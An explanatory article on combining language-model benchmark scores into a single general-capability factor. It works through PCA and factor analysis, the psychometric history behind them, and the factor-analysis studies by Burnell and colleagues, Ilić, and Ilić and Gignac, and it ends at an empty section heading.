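# Measuring the general capability of language models with one score from many benchmarks

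## How many benchmark scores become one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers and outside testers publish dozens of these scores, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exams and software repair. The scores tend to be correlated, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at medicine too. Researchers can therefore replace a model's many scores with one number and lose less information than one might expect. They call what this number measures a general factor, a term from intelligence testing.

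One reason for wanting such a number is to help AI safety researchers tell whether a model has become safer or only more capable. Researchers have built benchmarks for traits such as truthfulness, fairness or resistance to misuse, but general capability can affect these scores too. Suppose a developer's old model scored 65% on a truthfulness benchmark and its new one scores 80%. The developer may have made the model more honest, or the new model may just know more because it is larger and learned from more text. A model that knows more gives fewer false answers even if nobody worked on its honesty.

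In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. They point out that capability and safety are hard to separate even in principle. A more capable system causes fewer accidents through incompetence, but it can do more harm when used by someone who intends harm. Testing whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability requires a measure of capability that does not come from that benchmark. For this, they used each model's position on the first principal component of a set of capability benchmarks.

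Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to language models and lists ways a benchmark can fall short: the model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain errors, or the score may change when someone rewords the questions or changes the names in an arithmetic problem. Psychologists also use a narrower term, discriminant validity, for evidence that a test does not mainly measure some other property. A history exam written in such difficult prose that the marks depend mainly on reading ability has poor discriminant validity, even if its questions about history are good. Similarly, the worry about the truthfulness benchmark is that it mainly measures capability.

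### From a table of scores to correlations

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. Ren and colleagues call this table the benchmark matrix. Real tables have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the cells. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five core benchmarks.

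Analysts first standardise each column by subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Suppose the models in a table average 60% on benchmark A with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30% on B with a standard deviation of 4, and 80% on C with a standard deviation of 6. A model that scores 70%, 32% and 77% then has standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Without this step, the result would depend on the units, because the method that follows is based on variance, which depends on units (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). A chatbot rating that runs over hundreds of points would have far more influence than a column of percentages. However, a standardised score of 1.0 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the table, so the same model gets a lower score when the other models are stronger.

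The next step is to compute how closely each pair of columns agrees. For the Pearson correlation, one multiplies each model's two standardised scores and averages the products over the models. The result runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 only when the models' pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both benchmarks put the models in the same order. If four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on one benchmark and 1, 2, 3 and 90 on another, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.79. Principal component analysis normally uses Pearson correlations. Ren and colleagues use the Spearman correlation later to compare the finished capabilities score with a safety benchmark.

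### Principal component analysis, worked through

A model's standardised benchmark scores can be combined into one number by multiplying each score by its benchmark's weight and adding the results. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights that give this number the largest variance across models. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased just by scaling up all the weights.

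If R is the table of correlations between the benchmarks and w is the list of weights, the variance of the weighted sum is wᵀRw. Calculus shows that this variance is largest for a w that satisfies Rw = λw. Such a w is an eigenvector of R, which means that multiplying it by R scales it by its eigenvalue, λ, without changing its direction. The eigenvalue is also the variance of the resulting scores. With k benchmarks there are k eigenvectors, and the one with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component, PC1. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Every standardised column has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to k, and PC1's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by k.

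Now suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.8, and C correlates at 0.5 with each of them. Because A and B correlate equally with C, PC1 gives them the same weight, a, and gives C a weight b. The condition Rw = λw then reduces to two equations, 1.8a + 0.5b = λa and a + b = λb. Eliminating a and b gives λ² − 2.8λ + 1.3 = 0, which has the roots 2.21 and 0.59. The remaining eigenvalue, 0.20, corresponds to the difference between A and B.

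| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 2.21 | 73.7% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PC2 | 0.59 | 19.6% | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.86 |
| PC3 | 0.20 | 6.7% | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.00 |

The model with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 gets 0.61 × 1.0 + 0.61 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.5, or 0.66. PC1 scores in this table have a standard deviation of √2.21 = 1.49, so the model is a little under half a standard deviation above average. A second model with scores of 0.0, 0.26 and 1.0 also gets 0.66, although it does best on the third benchmark, where the first model does worst. The two models differ on PC2, but the single score uses only PC1 and so omits a quarter of the variance.

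The signs of the weights are arbitrary, because flipping all of them gives an equally good solution, so analysts choose the direction in which higher means better. Jolliffe and Cadima use the word "loading" for the weights themselves, but in some software it means the weights multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, which are the correlations between each benchmark and the component. In the example, those correlations are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.75.

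PCA can be applied to many kinds of measurements, not only those of ability. Jolliffe and Cadima apply it to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and all nine of its weights have the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. PC2 contrasts a tooth's length with its height and width, which is an aspect of shape. If PC1 of a benchmark matrix has all positive weights, it can likewise be interpreted as general performance.

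C has a lower weight in the example because it correlates less with A and B than they do with each other, regardless of its quality. If all three benchmarks correlated at 0.5, each would have a weight of 0.58. Near-duplicate benchmarks correlate strongly almost by construction, so they also get higher weights. For example, an analyst might start with one benchmark each for mathematics, coding and law, all correlating at 0.5, and then add a second mathematics benchmark that correlates at 0.95 with the first and at 0.5 with the others. The largest eigenvalue is then 2.75, and the weights are 0.55 for each mathematics benchmark and 0.44 each for coding and law. Mathematics as a whole now has two and a half times the weight of coding, up from equal weight. A model one standard deviation above average at mathematics, and average at everything else, moves from 0.41 to 0.67 standard deviations above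 the mean on PC1, although the model itself has not changed. PC1's share of the variance also rises slightly, from 67% to 69%, which might look like better evidence for a general factor.

### What positive correlations guarantee

Studies of language models tend to report both that the first principal component (PC1) explains a large share of the variance in benchmark scores and that every benchmark has a positive weight on it. Both findings follow mathematically from the positive correlations between benchmark scores.

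For the share, note that PC1 has the largest variance that any permitted weights can produce, so the variance under any other weights is a floor. Choose equal weights of 1/√k. The variance of the sum is then the total of all the entries in R, divided by k. R has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) other entries, whose mean we may call r, so the variance comes to 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by k gives the result:

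PC1's share of the variance ≥ r + (1 − r)/k

In the worked example, the mean correlation is 0.6, the floor is 73.3% and the actual share is 73.7%. The two can be just as close in real tables. For seven models from April to September 2024, Krakauer reports a mean correlation of 0.73 across four benchmarks and a PC1 share of 80%, and the formula also gives a floor of 80%. Shares from tables with different numbers of benchmarks are hard to compare, because the floor for a given mean correlation falls as benchmarks are added. With a mean correlation of 0.6, the share is at least 73% for three benchmarks and at least 63% for twelve.

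If every entry of R is positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that PC1 has only positive weights, once its direction is fixed so that higher is better. To see why, suppose some weights were positive and others negative. The variance wᵀRw is a sum of terms, one for each pair of benchmarks, and pairs whose weights have opposite signs contribute negative terms. Making all the weights positive would turn those terms positive and leave the others unchanged. The variance would rise, so the mixed weights could not have maximised it. No weight can be zero either, because Rw = λw makes each weight proportional to a sum of all the weights multiplied by positive correlations, which is above zero.

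The weights can also be nearly equal. On Krakauer's five core benchmarks they run from 0.44 to 0.46, and five equal weights would each be 0.447. Ranking models by PC1 on these benchmarks is therefore almost the same as ranking them by their average standardised score.

When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. A large first component and positive weights on every test summarize this pattern. They do not explain it or provide further evidence for a general ability.

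### Factor analysis and the number of factors

PCA compresses a table and takes no position on where the correlations came from. Factor analysis is a model of where they came from. In its simplest version each model has an unobserved quantity F, and its standardised score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = aⱼF + uⱼ

where aⱼ is the benchmark's loading and uⱼ is a part specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. The documentation of the statistics package SAS lists the critical assumptions: the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with the common factor. All the correlation between two benchmarks must then pass through F, and it equals the product of their loadings.

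For A, B and C, this means that the loadings must multiply to 0.8 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. The solution is 0.89 each for A and B and 0.56 for C. PCA put C's correlation with the component higher, at 0.75, because the component is a sum that includes C itself, along with the part of C that A and B don't share. The factor accounts for 64% of the variance, compared with 74% for PC1. It also reproduces the three correlations exactly, while PC1 implies a correlation of 0.68 between A and C instead of 0.5. The two methods often rank models alike, but a high "loading" from PCA is weaker evidence that a benchmark shares something with the others than the same figure from factor analysis.

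Testing the one-factor model takes at least four benchmarks. With only three, the model's three loadings can be fitted to the three correlations. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model rules out most correlation tables. In a table that fits the model, any two columns are proportional. For example, if mathematics correlates with law twice as strongly as coding does, it must also correlate with medicine twice as strongly as coding does. The example with two mathematics benchmarks breaks this rule badly, and an analyst would need another factor for the overlap between them. Psychometricians call factors that arise from artificial overlap of this sort, such as similar wording, "bloated specifics" (Braeken and van Assen, 2017, *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*).

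A popular rule for deciding how many factors to keep, usually credited to the statistician Henry Kaiser, is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. The rule would be sound with unlimited data, but in a finite sample it can keep factors that are pure noise. If the tests are unrelated, all the eigenvalues of their true correlation matrix equal 1, but chance correlations push about half of the sample eigenvalues above 1. Preacher and MacCallum warn of potentially serious consequences when researchers combine this rule with PCA and a routine rotation of the components instead of doing a proper factor analysis.

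*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) proposed the remedy now known as parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, but with no relation between the columns, and computes their eigenvalues. The first real eigenvalue is compared with the first eigenvalues from the random tables, the second with the second ones, and so on. The count stops at the first real eigenvalue that does not exceed the threshold set by its random counterparts. Braeken and van Assen recommend using their 95th percentile as the threshold.

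Chance affects eigenvalues more in tables of language model scores than in most psychological test data, because the tables contain few models. For unrelated tests, Braeken and van Assen give the upper edge of the sample eigenvalues as approximately (1 + √(k/n))², with k tests and n test-takers. This is 1.40 for ten tests and 300 people, but 2.67 for twelve benchmarks and 30 models. In a table of that second size, an eigenvalue of 1.5 for the second factor is little evidence that the factor is real, although Kaiser's rule would count it.

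Parallel analysis can also find too few factors when the first eigenvalue is very large, as it is in benchmark matrices. Eigenvalues must add up to the number of tests, so a large first one leaves little for the rest. Yet the method compares the second eigenvalue with those from random tables, where no dominant first factor has reduced the remaining variance. Braeken and van Assen simulated 200 test-takers on four distinct abilities that correlate at 0.6, with five tests for each. Parallel analysis found one factor. Their own criterion, which lowers the threshold for each later eigenvalue according to how much variance the earlier ones account for, found all four. Several strongly correlated abilities may therefore exist even when parallel analysis finds only one factor.

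### Why human test scores correlate

The positive manifold appeared in data on people as early as 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman published *General Intelligence*. The paper gives the correlations among six measures of boys at a preparatory school: classics, French, English, mathematics, the ability to tell musical pitches apart, and musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French. Their mean is 0.61, so PC1 of that table would account for at least 68% of the variance. Spearman's chief result for the school rested on 22 boys, a tiny sample by later standards.

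Spearman also saw the pattern that a one-factor model predicts. When the subjects are ordered from classics to music, the correlations shrink along each row and down each column, with almost no exceptions. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Spearman left the nature of this function open in the 1904 paper, but later called the factor *g* and attributed it to a kind of mental energy. Other psychologists have since proposed processing speed or working memory instead.

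Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, showed that such a table does not require any common function. Thomson made each "test" the total of a set of dice, with some dice counting towards more than one test. Two tests that share dice correlate, by an amount that depends on how many they share. For example, a test with 20 dice and a test with 21 that share 5 dice correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson laid out ten tests on 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards between two and five tests, so nothing resembled a general factor. Thomson and his students then threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys.

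The results passed Spearman's check for a general factor. The check measures how closely the columns of the correlation table rise and fall together, with 1 as the perfect value, and the dice results averaged 1.04 after correction for sampling error. Thomson also calculated the correlations this arrangement should give in the long run and compared them with those from an arrangement with a general factor. The two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to begin to tell them apart. Spearman objected that the overlaps had been arranged in advance. Thomson agreed, but replied that this didn't matter, because if any arrangement without a general factor can pass the check, passing cannot prove that there is one. Thomson was equally firm that the dice did not disprove general ability, since the mathematics left the question open.

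Applied to people, the idea is that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and tests correlate because the samples overlap. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarises critics' factual objections to this. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, though they should draw on few abilities. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest.

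In that 2006 paper van der Maas and colleagues offered another route to the same pattern, which they call mutualism. Abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. The authors borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes populations of species that benefit each other:

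dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ its rate of growth, and Kᵢ the ceiling it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above its own ceiling by an amount that depends on the other abilities. If two abilities have ceilings that vary independently from person to person, with equal variance, and each helps the other with strength m, their final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). A modest m of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55, even though the two abilities have no common source.

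Some direct evidence favours mutualism in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other. A mutualism model described the changes better than a model with a single underlying *g*. The study covers only two of the abilities in the manifold, over eighteen months, but it provides evidence about growth over time, which correlations from a single occasion cannot.

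### A summary need not be a cause

Psychologists on all sides of this dispute can compute the same first factor from the same scores, but they disagree about whether it corresponds to anything that makes people do well. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that produces them. Under mutualism, only psychometric *g* exists. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) describes *g* in that case as an index with no causal role, so looking for it in the genes or the brain would be useless. Similarly, a consumer price index summarises prices well but does not cause them to rise.

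Correlations between language models' benchmark scores have other possible explanations with no close human counterpart. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population. Each developer builds its next model to outdo the last, so early models do badly at everything and later ones do well at everything. Mixing the two in one table is enough to produce strong correlations. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers tune them with known benchmarks in mind. Any of these could produce a positive manifold, where scores on all the benchmarks correlate positively, even if no single ability underlies them.

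Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics until its standardised mathematics score rises by 1, while its coding and law scores stay the same. With three equally weighted benchmarks, the PC1 score rises by 0.58. This is appropriate for an index, because the model's average score has risen. But if PC1 measured a common cause, a rise in that cause should also have raised the coding and law scores, and perhaps the truthfulness score. An index is enough to show that a safety benchmark ranks models in much the same order as capability tests do. Predicting how the safety score will change when a developer makes the next model more capable requires knowing why the scores are correlated.

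## Two early factor analyses: three factors or one

Two studies applied factor analysis to language model scores and found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found one factor among more than a thousand models. Newer models have replaced the ones they studied, but the disagreement came largely from choices of models, tests and statistics that anyone computing a capabilities score still has to make.

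### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell and colleagues took their data from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large suite of tasks with published results for many developers' models. They used 27 of its 34 tasks, leaving out those with too many missing scores, those with no clear cognitive basis and one near-duplicate. The 29 models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Eight had undergone instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions and answering questions.

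The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Nearly all the correlations were positive. One of the few exceptions was the correlation of −0.25 between a law school admission test and judging whether film reviews were favourable. The formula in the previous section implies that the first principal component of this table must account for at least 58% of the variance.

Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which finds the point where adding another factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. This gave three factors. Many different sets of three factors reproduce a correlation table equally well, so analysts usually rotate the factors to get a set in which each task loads mainly on one. The team used a rotation that also allowed the factors to correlate with each other, then named each factor after the tasks with the highest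 loadings on it.

| Factor | Typical tasks | Share of variance | Correlation with model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarising news, answering questions about a passage | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems, abstract pattern puzzles | 31% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next piece of a text | 17% | 0.49 | −0.50 |

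Larger models did better on all three factors. Size is measured as the logarithm of the parameter count, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters counts as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The authors conclude that size matters more for comprehension than for the other two factors, but the evidence is weak because there are so few models. The 95% confidence intervals for comprehension (0.46 to 0.85) and reasoning (0.19 to 0.73) overlap considerably.

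Safety researchers care about two of the tasks with the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. Both loadings were slightly above 1, which is possible when factors correlate, because loadings are then weights rather than correlations. TruthfulQA correlated at 0.92 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out the answers to such questions rather than recall them, because what it remembers from its training text may mislead it.

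### How much depends on a few models

Burnell and colleagues report three statistics on how well their model reproduced the correlations, and all three are poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and analysts commonly look for about 0.95. It measures how much the factor model reduces error relative to a baseline model in which no two tasks correlate. The Tucker–Lewis index, which makes a similar comparison but penalises complexity, was 0.61. The root mean square error of approximation, which measures the error per degree of freedom, was 0.26. It should be close to zero, and values above about 0.1 usually count as bad.

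The paper attributes the poor fit to the small sample. That is a fair explanation, because fit statistics can look bad even for a correct factor model when there are about as many tests as test-takers. With two fewer language models, the usual maximum likelihood calculation could not have run, because the correlation matrix would have had no inverse. So the poor fit doesn't refute the three factors, but it doesn't support them either.

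As a check, the team ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which starts from a probability distribution over possible solutions and updates it on the data. Such methods work better with small samples. This version estimates the number of factors along with everything else, and assigns each task to one factor at most. It also favoured three factors with much the same tasks in each, although it assigned the law school test to none of them. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one method. However, both analyses used the same 29 models, so any peculiarity of those models would affect both.

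Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor. The next best model scored 1.0, and more than half of the models were within 0.2 of one another near the bottom. The two InstructGPT models account for almost four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore reflect little more than the difference between two models that could do the reasoning tasks and many that could not. The 0.92 correlation between truthfulness and mathematics may also be due largely to these two models.

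The finding that instruction tuning correlates negatively with language modelling has a similar weakness. The smallest InstructGPT model scored 4.0 standard deviations below average on the language modelling factor and the next smallest scored 1.7 below, while both davinci models were above average. Without the two small models, the published factor scores give a correlation of about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Burnell and colleagues point out that a negative correlation makes sense, since instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting ordinary text, but they also suggest that the two small models may have been too small to tune without damage.

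### One factor in 1,232 models

Ilić analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table run by the company Hugging Face. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, with a median of 13 billion. The leaderboard covered 60 tests. Three were separate benchmarks: ARC Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene) and TruthfulQA. The other 57 were the subject exams that make up MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering fields from law to chemistry.

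Most of these questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If most models can only guess on a test, its scores are mainly noise. Ilić therefore kept a test only if at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more on it. This left 22 tests, 19 of them from MMLU.

The average correlation between them was 0.84, and a single factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance. A high average correlation by itself implies a large share for the first factor, so these two results are nearly the same. Ilić repeated the analysis on 88 models and 10 tests from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, and again found an average correlation of 0.84 and a factor with 85% of the variance.

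Ilić contrasts this with human intelligence tests, where the general factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variance and the average loading is about 0.6, compared with 0.92 for the models. Ilić suggests, among other explanations, that the model scores contain less measurement error and that none of the models had unusually heavy training in one ability. The tests were also much more alike than those in a human battery, which might combine vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and visual puzzles. People's scores on nineteen multiple-choice exams in the same format would probably correlate strongly too.

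To check that the factor did not depend on which tests were chosen, Ilić drew 20 of the 60 tests at random, split them into two sets of ten and extracted a factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. But 57 of the 60 tests were MMLU exams, so on average 19 of the 20 in each draw came from MMLU. The result shows that different sets of MMLU exams rank models in almost the same order, but it is little evidence of how the models would compare on very different tasks.

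The evidence for a single factor was also slightly weaker than the headline figure suggests. Three of Ilić's four methods for counting factors indicated one, but parallel analysis indicated two. Ilić rejected the second factor because it correlated at 0.80 with the first, raised the variance explained only to 87% and had no coherent interpretation. Ilić added that parallel analysis is known to count slightly too many factors. But Braeken and van Assen's simulations showed that when the first factor is this dominant, parallel analysis is more likely to count too few. On the other hand, many of the 1,232 models on the leaderboard were variants of one another, so the table held less independent information than that number implies, which would make parallel analysis count too many. The only test that loaded mainly on the rejected factor was TruthfulQA, which had been one of the purest measures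 of reasoning in the HELM data.

Ilić also compared the factor with parameter counts and found a Kendall correlation of 0.49. A Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, 0.49 means that the larger model had the higher factor score in about three out of four pairs. Kendall correlations are generally lower than Pearson correlations for the same relationship. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, 0.49 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.70, the same as Burnell and colleagues found between size and comprehension.

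### Removing near-copies

A year later, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published a revised version of the study in the journal *Intelligence*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with 3,862 models but based its main results on 591.

Ilić and Gignac excluded models that were not distinct enough, because most models on a public leaderboard are not new. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and submit the result under a new name, so a popular model may appear dozens of times with almost identical scores. They tried three ways of excluding such models, and the strictest removed 3,271 models, or 85% of the total. The paper cites two common tools for finding near-copies. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and the DBSCAN algorithm groups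 data points that lie close together.

Near-copies among the models make estimates look more precise than they are, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the 3,862 models amounted to 591 independent ones, an analyst who counted them all as independent would report margins 2.6 times too narrow.

They can also change the correlations. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 across 100 distinct models. Users then upload 50 variants of one popular model that scores two standard deviations above average on both tests. The correlation across all 150 entries rises to 0.79, although the variants add no new evidence about how the two abilities are related. Fifty variants of a model that was strong on one test and weak on the other would lower the correlation.

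In the reduced sample, Ilić and Gignac analysed 12 tests, chosen to match four abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a widely used classification of human abilities: reasoning about new problems, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The average correlation was 0.73. They then fitted a bifactor model, in which a test can load on a general factor and also on a narrower group factor:

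xⱼ = aⱼG + bⱼS + uⱼ

G is the general factor, S is the group factor shared by some of the tests, and uⱼ is specific to test j. G and S are uncorrelated by assumption, so S captures only the overlap among those tests that G does not explain.

The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The knowledge tests and the reading and writing tests formed a single group factor. Neither the quantitative tests nor the reasoning tests had a group factor of their own, but the authors warn that their reasoning tests were mediocre, because two actually tested mathematics and none used the abstract pattern puzzles that psychologists prefer. A composite of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading on the general factor.

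Part of the fall from 85% to 66% comes from the switch to a bifactor model. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component would still have accounted for at least 75% of the variance. The bifactor model gives a lower figure because it assigns some of the overlap among the knowledge and reading tests to their group factor. The rest could come from removing near-copies or from choosing more varied tests. Comparing the two papers cannot separate these effects because both changes happened at once.

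Parameter count explained about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Scores rose most steeply between 100 million and 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Among the largest models, size had essentially no relationship with the group factor. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the gains may have slowed because, as earlier work found, extra parameters help much less if developers do not also increase the amount of training text. Ilić and Gignac could not test this because they lacked data on training text for most models. Kearns argues that factors like these mostly reflect model size.

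### Ability, achievement or intelligence

The 2023 preprint calls its factor *g*, after the factor in human test scores, and describes it as general intelligence. The 2024 paper more cautiously calls its factor "artificial general ability". It leaves open whether this ability amounts to artificial general intelligence or "merely artificial general achievement", so "achievement" is one interpretation of the factor rather than the paper's name for it. Later papers label the factor in other ways, which makes this distinction easy to miss.

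The distinction between intelligence and achievement comes from *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024). It defines intelligence, in people or machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve goals new to whoever is attempting them. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. A law graduate's bar exam mark measures achievement, because candidates spend months studying for the exam. The same graduate's score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is better evidence of intelligence.

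Research on people shows why novelty matters. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised memorising strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, compared with about seven for a typical adult. In other research, training on digits did not improve people's memory even for letters. People who repeat the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a 36-question test of abstract reasoning, get about two more questions right each time. Studies attribute this to familiarity and better test-taking strategies, and find no gain in reasoning.

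Language models may be like people who have practised for a test. Developers sometimes train them on questions like those in the test, and the test questions themselves can accidentally end up in the training text. Gignac and Szodorai therefore think that existing evidence supports artificial achievement more than artificial intelligence. They suggested that "artificial general achievement" might better describe what the two 2023 factor analyses had found.

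Ilić and Gignac discuss a way to test this question, proposed by the psychologist Douglas Detterman in 2011 after IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of intelligence tests for the machine. In the easier version, programmers could give the machine suitable data and algorithms after learning what the tests involved. In the harder version, it would have to manage with what it already had. Ilić and Gignac say that language models arguably meet the harder version to some extent, because developers know that they should not train on benchmarks. They also note that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make errors that people of modest ability would avoid.

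Factor analysis cannot settle this, because achievements correlate as well. Four of the six measures in Spearman's 1904 table were school subjects, and they correlated strongly. A general factor could likewise appear if some developers trained on more text, covering more of the subjects in every exam. Gignac and Szodorai suggest testing memory span, which is harder to dismiss as achievement, to see whether it correlates with the other scores. They also suggest experiments that would be impossible with people, such as changing a model's processing speed to see whether the correlations between its abilities change.

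The label makes no difference for ranking existing models on familiar kinds of tests, but it matters more when someone uses the factor to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. A model that scores highly because its training covered the benchmark material might have no advantage on those tasks.

### Why the studies counted differently

| Data | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Factors | Variance explained |
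|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, correlated | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | One | 85% |
| GLUE, 2023 | 88 | 10 | 0.84 | One | 85% |
| Hugging Face data, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one group | 66% for the general factor |

The percentages exaggerate the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues reported factors after rotation, which spreads the variance over all of them, while Ilić reported a single factor, which cannot be rotated. Before rotation, the first dimension of the HELM table also dominates, explaining at least 58% of the variance. That is still well below Ilić's 85%, so rotation doesn't explain the whole difference.

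The first explanation Ilić offers is the small size of the samples. With only 29 models, two unusual ones can produce a factor, as the reasoning scores suggest. But a small sample makes results unreliable without biasing them in any particular direction, so sample size alone cannot explain why the HELM correlations were lower.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. HELM includes three tasks that test prediction directly by measuring how many bits per byte a model needs to encode a text; the better it predicts the text, the fewer it needs. The tasks apply this measurement to three different collections of English. Their scores correlate with one another at 0.91 to 0.96, but with GSM8K at only 0.21 to 0.37. Together with BLiMP, a grammar test, they make up the language modelling factor. Ilić's data contained no similar tasks, so this factor could not have appeared there. It is debatable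 whether the factor represents an ability or just a method of measurement, since including the same measurement three times reliably produces a factor. Psychometricians criticise similar factors as "bloated specifics".

Leaving out those tasks would not remove the split between comprehension and reasoning. TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU appear in both studies. In the HELM data, the first two correlated at only 0.30, while MMLU correlated at 0.64 with HellaSwag and 0.74 with TruthfulQA. The difficulty of the tests may explain the split. Most of the HELM models were so poor at reasoning tasks that their scores bunched near the bottom, while their comprehension scores still varied. Ilić found one factor after removing tests so hard that models mostly guessed. With those tests left in, the leaderboard data also produced three correlated factors, although they made no theoretical sense.

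Another possibility is that both studies are right and a general factor lies behind Burnell and colleagues' three. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. Gignac and Szodorai take the average correlation, 0.39, as a sign of a general factor, and Ilić had already suggested something similar.

Fitting such a higher-order factor to the three correlations gives loadings of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The higher-order factor would then be indistinguishable from comprehension, which makes it a strange candidate for general intelligence. The estimate is also very rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between reasoning and language modelling runs from −0.14 to 0.53. With only three correlations to fit, the HELM data are compatible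 with a general factor but can't be used to test whether there is one.

Other researchers have since found strong general dimensions in other sets of scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports that one principal component explains 75% of the variance across eight Danish tasks. *metabench*, a study of more than 5,000 models, reports in its abstract high correlations within and between six benchmarks.

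### Dependence on the sample of models and tests

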